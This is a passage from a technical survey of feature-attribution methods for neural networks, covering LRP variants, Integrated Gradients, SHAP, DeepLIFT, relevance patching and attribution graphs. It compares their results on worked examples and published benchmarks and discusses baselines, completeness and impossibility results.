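CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST, which has short sentences, but hardly better on IMDB, which has long reviews. When You et al. switched off softmax propagation in only some layers, they found the largest gains in the middle and later ones. They suggest that the softmax rule fails where scores are large but similar, because attention then looks evenly spread and the slopes are a poor guide to how much would change if a token were removed.

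The last row of the table is a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the correct answer. On both datasets it was worse than either LRP method at ranking tokens for removal in sequence, because the effect of removing a token alone doesn't determine the effect of removing it after others. The results support CP-LRP for predicting single removals in short texts, but otherwise the two LRP methods performed similarly. *Playing the Network Backward* gives some support for holding attention fixed in image models too. It reports that its own method located objects better with attention fixed (0.711) than with the full gradient through attention (0.624).

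Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) introduce LTP in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. The method starts with the direction in embedding space that raises the correct next word's score and passes it backward through a frozen, linearised transformer. It divides this signal between the query, key and value paths using adjustable weights that sum to 1. In a linear network, LTP gives the same attributions as sending each token forward separately, but it takes one backward pass instead of one forward pass per token. LTP uses AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax, which Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge breaks completeness.

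The test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct removes tokens by replacing their embeddings with zeros. The score is the probability of the correct word when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability when only those tokens are removed, summarised over different numbers of top-ranked tokens.

| Method | Recalling facts | Answering questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
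| Gradient × Input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Gradient × Input was barely better than chance on two of the three tasks, as one might expect from its treatment of layer normalisation. LTP had the best score on all three, but on the question-answering task it beat a plain average of attention weights by only about two points.

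### Tests against known answers

Removing tokens disturbs the model, so some researchers look for cases where they know in advance which tokens should matter. Arras and colleagues use subject-verb agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the plural verb depends on "keys", not "cabinet". They explain the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb forms and measure, among other things, how much of the positive relevance falls on the subject. They test BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 on real sentences rather than templates.

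The comparison covers CP-LRP, AttnLRP, two gradient methods and ALTI-Logit, which is also based on frozen attention and normalisation. ALTI-Logit traces contributions back through the attention blocks but stops at the feed-forward blocks, the ordinary neural layers between them. Its token attributions therefore don't sum to the output score unless the amounts left at those blocks are included. ALTI-Logit and the two forms of LRP had each outperformed other methods in earlier evaluations, but nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with LRP directly.

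Grammar provides a clear answer about English, but not about how a model works. A model could infer the plural from a word such as "these", and an attribution method that correctly reported this would score worse when judged against grammar.

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) checks LRP's attributions against the marker genes biologists already know for many cell types. The transformers take the activity of genes in a single cell as input, and a simple classifier on top predicts the cell's type. Across two datasets of about 61,000 cells each, LRP ranked the marker genes far higher than a ranking by gene activity did. For the 22 subtypes of blood cell, LRP also ranked them higher when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong.

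The researchers then examined four pairs of similar subtypes that share two marker genes. The shared genes had almost no relevance on their own, and their relevance came mainly from interactions with the other genes in the cell.

They also simulated cells with 128 genes and a fully known network of which genes regulate which, to compare LRP's relevance with the true connections. Their conclusions depended strongly on which baseline they chose and what they counted as a chance result. This is a warning for studies of real cells, where no one knows the full network.

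### When a good-looking map sums to zero

Some image transformers progressively merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows, and AttnLRP has no rules for these steps. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) used plain gradients for these steps in five such models and found that relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its proper total.

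The maps still looked right. A map that sums to zero still has a brightest pixel, so a test that only checks whether this pixel lies on the object can't detect the fault. HiLRP avoids this fault by treating every attention and merging step as a combination of four operations: linear maps, products, normalisations and rearrangements. Each operation has one rule that conserves relevance, and the rule for attention holds the attention weights fixed, as in CP-LRP.

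Nishankar and colleagues compared 14 methods on 10 models. They checked whether each method conserved relevance and how well its maps agreed with Shapley values estimated by sampling over image segments. They report that only HiLRP remained valid by these standards on every family of models. Agreement with Shapley values is the better evidence, because HiLRP conserves relevance by construction. They also report that HiLRP's brightest pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases on one model, EfficientViT, compared with 55% for competing methods. But they warn that a fixed blob in the centre of the image does extremely well on this test when objects are large and centred.

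### Relevance patching

The same backward pass can give attributions to components inside the network. Researchers often use activation patching to find which component of a language model produces a behaviour. They run the model on an original prompt and on an altered one, copy one component's activation from the altered run into the original run, and measure how the output changes. This measures the effect of a real intervention, but it needs a separate run for every component.

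Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) × slope.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the slope with the multiplier that LRP would apply to the activation. The altered prompt serves as a baseline, and the formula has the same form as DeepLIFT's. But RelP computes its multipliers only from the original run, whereas DeepLIFT uses both runs.

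The vector (4, 2, 0) shows when this helps. The output is again the first number after layer normalisation, 1.22.

| Altered vector | True change in output | Attribution patching | RelP with normalisation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.61 |

When the whole vector is removed, RelP gives the exact effect and attribution patching misses it completely. When the vector is only halved, layer normalisation cancels the change, and attribution patching correctly predicts no effect. Replacing the slope therefore does not improve the estimate for every intervention, and one has to check it on the interventions of interest.

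Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well the estimates from attribution patching and RelP correlated with the effects measured by activation patching on the same components. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The altered prompt in each pair swaps the two people. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP was also better across the other seven models, especially for feed-forward outputs and for the running total that each layer adds to. These results show that RelP finds the right components, but correlation ignores scale, so they don't show that RelP gets the size of the effects right.

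Another test was to find the internal features that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses for subject-verb agreement. RelP found sets of features about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients, without the extra computation of averaging over many points.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation for one prompt. The feed-forward blocks are not linear, so they replace them with a separately trained network whose features are easier to interpret, and add an error term for whatever it fails to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. A backward pass from the feature computes these contributions, which become the edges of the graph.

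A graph of this kind describes the replacement network, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This confirms that the model uses the intermediate step, but it doesn't test the size of each edge. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas", because attention is frozen.

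## When the two kinds of method agree

The minimum network contains no attention or normalisation, so every method in the earlier sections applies to it without special rules. The table lists their attributions at (3, 2), where the output is 2, against the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0. It also includes occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output. Removing either feature lowers the output from 2 to 0, so occlusion gives (2, 2). "Always" means that the attributions sum to the change in output whenever the method's usual conditions hold. "Here" means that they do for this network but may not for others.

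| Method | Attributions | Sum to the change in output? | Fitted to masked outputs? | Computed through the internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | (1, 1) | Always | Yes | No |
| LIME, weight halved per absent feature | (1.33, 1.33) | No, 2.67 | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | No, 4 | Only to single removals | No |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 2) | Always | No | Yes |
| Gradient × Input | (0, 2) | Here | No | Yes |
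| LRP, basic rule | (0, 2) | Here | No | Yes |
| LRP, ε = 1 | (0.5, 0.67) | No, 1.17 | No | Yes |
| LRP, γ = 1 | (1.8, 0.2) | Here | No | Yes |
| LRP, positive-only | (2, 0) | Here | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 2) | Always, without gates | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1, 1) | Always, without gates | No | Yes |
| Deep SHAP | (0, 2), or (1, 1) with whole neurons as components | Always | No | Yes |
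| Plain gradient | (0, 1) | No, 1 | No | Yes |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | No, 1 | No | Yes |

A method's group does not determine the scores it gives. Kernel SHAP never uses the network's internals, yet it gives the same answer as RevealCancel, a backward method. LRP alone gives four different answers.

### One number per feature can't match every removal

Occlusion is exactly right about each single removal, but its numbers add up to twice the change in output. Ancona and colleagues turned this tension into a test called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features, the attributions in the set add up to the drop in output when all n features are set to zero:

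Σ φᵢ over S = f(x) − f(x with S set to zero).

If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. If n is 1, occlusion satisfies it by construction.

No method can satisfy the test for every n on the minimum network. For n = 1, φ₁ and φ₂ must both be 2, because removing either feature lowers the output by 2. For n = 2, they must sum to 2, because removing both features also lowers the output by 2. This proof doesn't depend on how a method calculates φ₁ and φ₂, so it applies to every row of the table.

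The two kinds of method generally agree when the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that, with a zero baseline, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale, occlusion and the ε rule with negligible ε then all give each feature its weight times its value. The slope is the same everywhere, so it makes no difference whether a method uses the slope at the input, an average slope or the effect of removing the feature. Kernel SHAP and LIME without a limit on the number of features also give these values, since a linear surrogate can match a linear model on every mask. The positive-only rule is an exception, giving (2, 0) for a linear model with contributions of 5 and −3.

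According to the same proposition, the methods pass for every n only if the model is linear, but the proof rules out only interactions between features and still allows each feature to have a nonlinear effect. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals 13 at (3, 2). Removing x₁ lowers the output by 9, removing x₂ lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 13. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (9, 4), which passes for n = 1 and n = 2, while Gradient × Input gives (18, 8) and fails. One number per feature can therefore match every removal if the features' effects add up, whatever the shape of each effect, but this additivity does not guarantee that all five methods give the same numbers.

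### How far real networks miss

For networks with interactions, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to passing the test. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features at each set size, from one feature to about 80% of them. They computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the drop in output when those features were removed, and averaged it over about a thousand inputs.

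The study dates from 2017 and covered networks that are small by current standards:

- two kinds of network for handwritten digits (MNIST), each with four activation functions
- a convolutional network for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10)
- Inception v3 for larger photographs (ImageNet)
- a shallow network and an LSTM for film reviews (IMDB).

On the shallow film-review network, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size. Each word seems to have contributed independently of the others, so the network was close to linear in practice. Elsewhere, occlusion best identified the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely except on the LSTM, where the gates caused them to differ. On Inception v3, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even whether a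 feature raised or lowered the score.

One handwritten zero illustrates the difference between small and large sets. When the researchers removed pixels in the order of their attributions, occlusion's ranking changed the score faster at first. After about 20 pixels, Integrated Gradients' ranking had the larger effect. Integrated Gradients had given high attributions to the empty middle of the digit, where each pixel may matter little alone but several together can matter a lot.

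These results also depend on how pixels were removed. Removed pixels were set to zero, which is mid-grey here because the images were scaled to run from −1 to 1. Removing pixels therefore turned both pen strokes and background grey instead of erasing the strokes.

### Sharing out the terms of a Taylor series

The methods differ in how they divide interactions between features. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) expand the model around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms such as 4x₁, 3x₂² and x₁x₂. A term with one feature is an independent effect, and a term with several is an interaction. They then describe each of the fourteen methods as a rule for dividing these terms among the features.

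Here are the shares for two interactions at (3, 2), with a zero baseline:

| Term | Value | Shapley values | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 6 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| x₁x₂² | 12 | (6, 6) | (4, 8) | (12, 12) | (12, 24) |

Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions for the product x₁x₂. Occlusion and Gradient × Input give different ones because they assign the whole product to each feature and so count it twice. Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree only when the powers differ, as in x₁x₂².

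The methods divide the term differently because Shapley values add features one at a time, while Integrated Gradients increases them all together. When features are added one at a time, a term stays at zero until all its features are present, so the last one added gets the whole term. Each feature is last in the same number of orders, so Shapley values divide the term equally. For Integrated Gradients, at a fraction α of the way along the line, x₁x₂² has grown to α³ times its final value. x₂ contributes two of the three factors of α, so it gets two thirds of the term.

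Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree for any baseline if the model is a sum of smooth functions of single features or a product of different features, each to the first power. Their examples of disagreement are x₁x₂² and the maximum of two numbers, which a ReLU network can easily compute. For the maximum at (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0).

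Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree on the product x₁x₂/3 but not on the minimum network, because masks leave out a function's slopes between the baseline and the input. Both functions output 2 at (3, 2) and 0 if either feature is missing. Kernel SHAP uses only the outputs for the four combinations of present and missing features, so it gives (1, 1) for both functions. Integrated Gradients uses the slopes, which differ, so it gives (1, 1) for the product but (0, 2) for the minimum.

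Deng and colleagues link their Taylor series to masks through the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that measures what a set of features adds beyond everything its smaller subsets add. They prove that it equals the sum of all the Taylor terms containing exactly those features. In the threshold neuron at (1, 2), x₁ alone adds 0 and x₂ alone adds 1. The full output is 2, so the pair adds 1 more. Shapley values split this extra 1 equally, which gives attributions of (0.5, 1.5). Occlusion counts all of it for each feature, which gives (1, 2). Integrated Gradients in effect assigns two thirds of it to x₁ and one third to x₂, which gives (2/3, 4/3).

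#### Where the account breaks down

The dividend works for any function, but the Taylor series does not. The threshold neuron outputs 0 everywhere near its baseline, so every term of its series is 0, even though its output at (1, 2) is 2. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to ReLU networks and substitute the smooth softplus function for ReLU.

They also propose that a faithful method should include almost every term, assign no part of a term to features outside it, and distribute each term exactly once. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP and both DeepLIFT rules meet all three criteria. Occlusion fails because it distributes interactions more than once. The αβ rule fails because it can assign part of an interaction among negatively contributing inputs to an input that contributes positively.

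Gradient × Input fails on x₁x₂ because it counts the product twice, giving the full value of 6 to each feature. According to the paper, Gradient × Input and the ε rule fail because they use only first-order terms, such as 4x₁. But x₁x₂ has no first-order terms around zero, so a method that used only those terms would give each feature 0.

The analysis also treats DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and the αβ rule one layer at a time. Deep SHAP has the same sharing rule as Shapley values, which is correct for a single layer. But when the rule is applied layer by layer through the minimum network's weighted sums and ReLUs, it gives (0, 2), while the network's Shapley values are (1, 1).

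The experimental check does not settle this either. On a small sigmoid network, the formulas for seven methods, using only first- and second-order terms, differed from the actual attributions by less than 3% on average. But none of the seven methods passes relevance back by its own layer rules, and the baseline was the input plus random noise, so the series only had to be accurate over a short distance.

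### Is the baseline or the method to blame?

Methods often rank the features of the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022, after finding it on real datasets. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) reproduced it on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They argue that the main cause is that the methods measure effects from different baselines.

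A linear model illustrates their argument. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 2 in the data, and consider a person with values (1, 2.5). Against a zero baseline the attributions are (1, 2.5), so x₂ ranks first. Against the average person they are (1, 0.5), so x₁ ranks first. But changing the baseline lowers x₂'s attribution by exactly 2 for everyone, so across many people, x₂'s attributions under the two baselines have a correlation of 1.

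Koenen and Wright compared attributions one feature at a time. They generated data from 12 independent features whose effects add up, trained 200 ReLU networks for each setting, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. With standard scaling, most methods came close to the true effects and to one another, but plain gradients and the αβ rule did not. Gradient × Input, which equals the basic LRP rule on these networks, did well for linear effects but worse for curved or stepped ones.

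Data scaling mattered because it changes what a value of zero represents. When a feature's average was far from zero, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable. Using the average as the baseline for Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT largely fixed both problems.

Another test used 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome, and checked whether the size of each method's attributions identified that half. Plain gradients, which had failed to measure each feature's effect, were nearly perfect for linear effects and categories. A weight shows that a feature matters even for a person whose value is average, whereas the feature's share for that person may be 0.

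The evidence that baselines cause the methods to disagree is limited because Koenen and Wright's data contain no interactions or correlated features, as they partly acknowledge. Feng and colleagues proved that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on additive models when they use the same baseline, so the simulations tested the case in which the choice of method matters least.

The two running examples separate the causes. Reading across a row changes the method, and comparing rows for one model changes the baseline:

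| Model and input | Baseline | Shapley values | DeepLIFT Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold neuron, (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Threshold neuron, (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Minimum network, (3, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Minimum network, (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

For the threshold neuron, the baseline matters far more than the method. For the minimum network with a zero baseline, switching methods alone moves a whole unit of attribution from one feature to the other. The methods agree in the other rows because either only one feature that affects the result differs from the baseline, or the neuron stays active all the way from the baseline to the input.

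Feng and colleagues held the baseline fixed in a simulation, training ReLU networks on 10,000 simulated cases and explaining 100 points. When the true function was additive, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients should have been identical, but they differed slightly, so the trained network must have contained small interactions that were absent from the data. When the data did contain interactions, the two methods differed more, though not much more than they did when applied to the true function. Feng and colleagues judge the differences small enough to choose between the methods by convenience, and favour Shapley values because these also work for decision trees.

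That advice may not carry over to large models. In the 2025 tests on BERT by You and colleagues, for instance, Integrated Gradients scores had almost no correlation with the effect of removing single tokens.

### Shares and slopes

Two methods can agree and still give attributions that are unsuitable for some purposes. The threshold neuron, for example, has the same local slopes at (1, 2) and (2, 2) but different outputs. Attributions that depend only on the slopes therefore can't satisfy completeness at both points, because they can't add up to two different changes in output.

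The same argument applies to any model whose output varies while its slopes stay fixed, including a linear one. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation give fixed attributions where the slopes are fixed, so they lack completeness. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values keep completeness, and their attributions vary with the input even where the slopes don't. Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition avoids the choice between fixed attributions and completeness by adding a separate share for each bias.

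### When a complete attribution is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if adding two models together also adds their attributions. If the model class is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This applies to tasks such as describing local behaviour, finding features that a model should not rely on, and advising people how to change a decision.

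A model with one feature is enough to see how completeness can hide local behaviour. Compare these two functions at x = 1, with baseline 0:

f(x) = x
g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(6x − 4).

Both f and g rise from 0 to 1, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1, f has a slope of 1, while g has passed its peak and has a slope of −3. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether raising x slightly would raise or lower the output. Running the model at x = 1 and x = 1.01 shows which it would do. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, and show that running the model repeatedly can then do better than many complex attribution methods.

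The theorem covers a method only if it meets both conditions, and LRP generally does not:

- **The basic rule** on ReLU networks equals Gradient × Input. Slopes add when functions add, so the rule is linear, but biases can break completeness, as they do in the threshold neuron.
- **The positive-only rule** is not linear. At (3, 2), it gives (3, 0) for ReLU(x₁). Subtracting ReLU(x₂) leaves an output of 1 and attributions of (1, 0). The new term doesn't involve x₁, so a linear method would have left x₁ with 3.

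Without biases, the basic rule is both complete and linear. But dividing each attribution by the input's value gives the slope, as long as that value is not 0, so a user can do better than guess about very small changes. The pair f and g can't arise, because a bias-free ReLU network with one non-negative input computes a straight line. This class of networks is too simple for the theorem's conclusion to hold for very small changes.

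DeepLIFT Rescale is complete on networks without gates, but it isn't linear in the function a network computes. Networks A and B, from the section on LRP, compute the same function, so A − B is always 0. Rescale still gives A − B the attributions (−0.5, 0.5).

A method isn't better just because the theorem doesn't cover it. For example, the positive-only rule, which falls outside the theorem, can also give credit to an input that has no effect. The theorem also doesn't show that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey draw that conclusion from it. Two methods could return the same numbers and both be useless for the task.

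### When an explanation narrows down the model

The comparison with random guessing applies to a particular task. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more generally whether a reader learns anything substantial about the model from an explanation. They start with all the functions the model might be, given what the reader already knows, and keep those that match its prediction at the input. Then they keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random noise.

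A plain gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. Such a function can have a given value and slope at one point and do almost anything a short distance away, so the set of functions that match both is as complex as the original set. SHAP is likewise not informative if the model could be any decision tree. Günther and colleagues do not list LRP among the methods they analyse, but they note that many of their negative results carry over to explanations derived from the gradient. LRP's basic rule on ReLU networks is one such explanation.

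Further assumptions can make the explanations informative. Gradients are informative if the function's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP is informative if the trees are shallow. Alternatively, the provider can guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. Günther and colleagues call current local explanations meaningless for auditing without such assurances, and doubt that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

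"Meaningless" is a fair description for someone who receives one list of numbers from a company and can't test the model, but it is too strong for a developer who can. For instance, after LIME highlighted the word "Posting", anyone with access to the newsgroup classifier could delete that word and run the model again.
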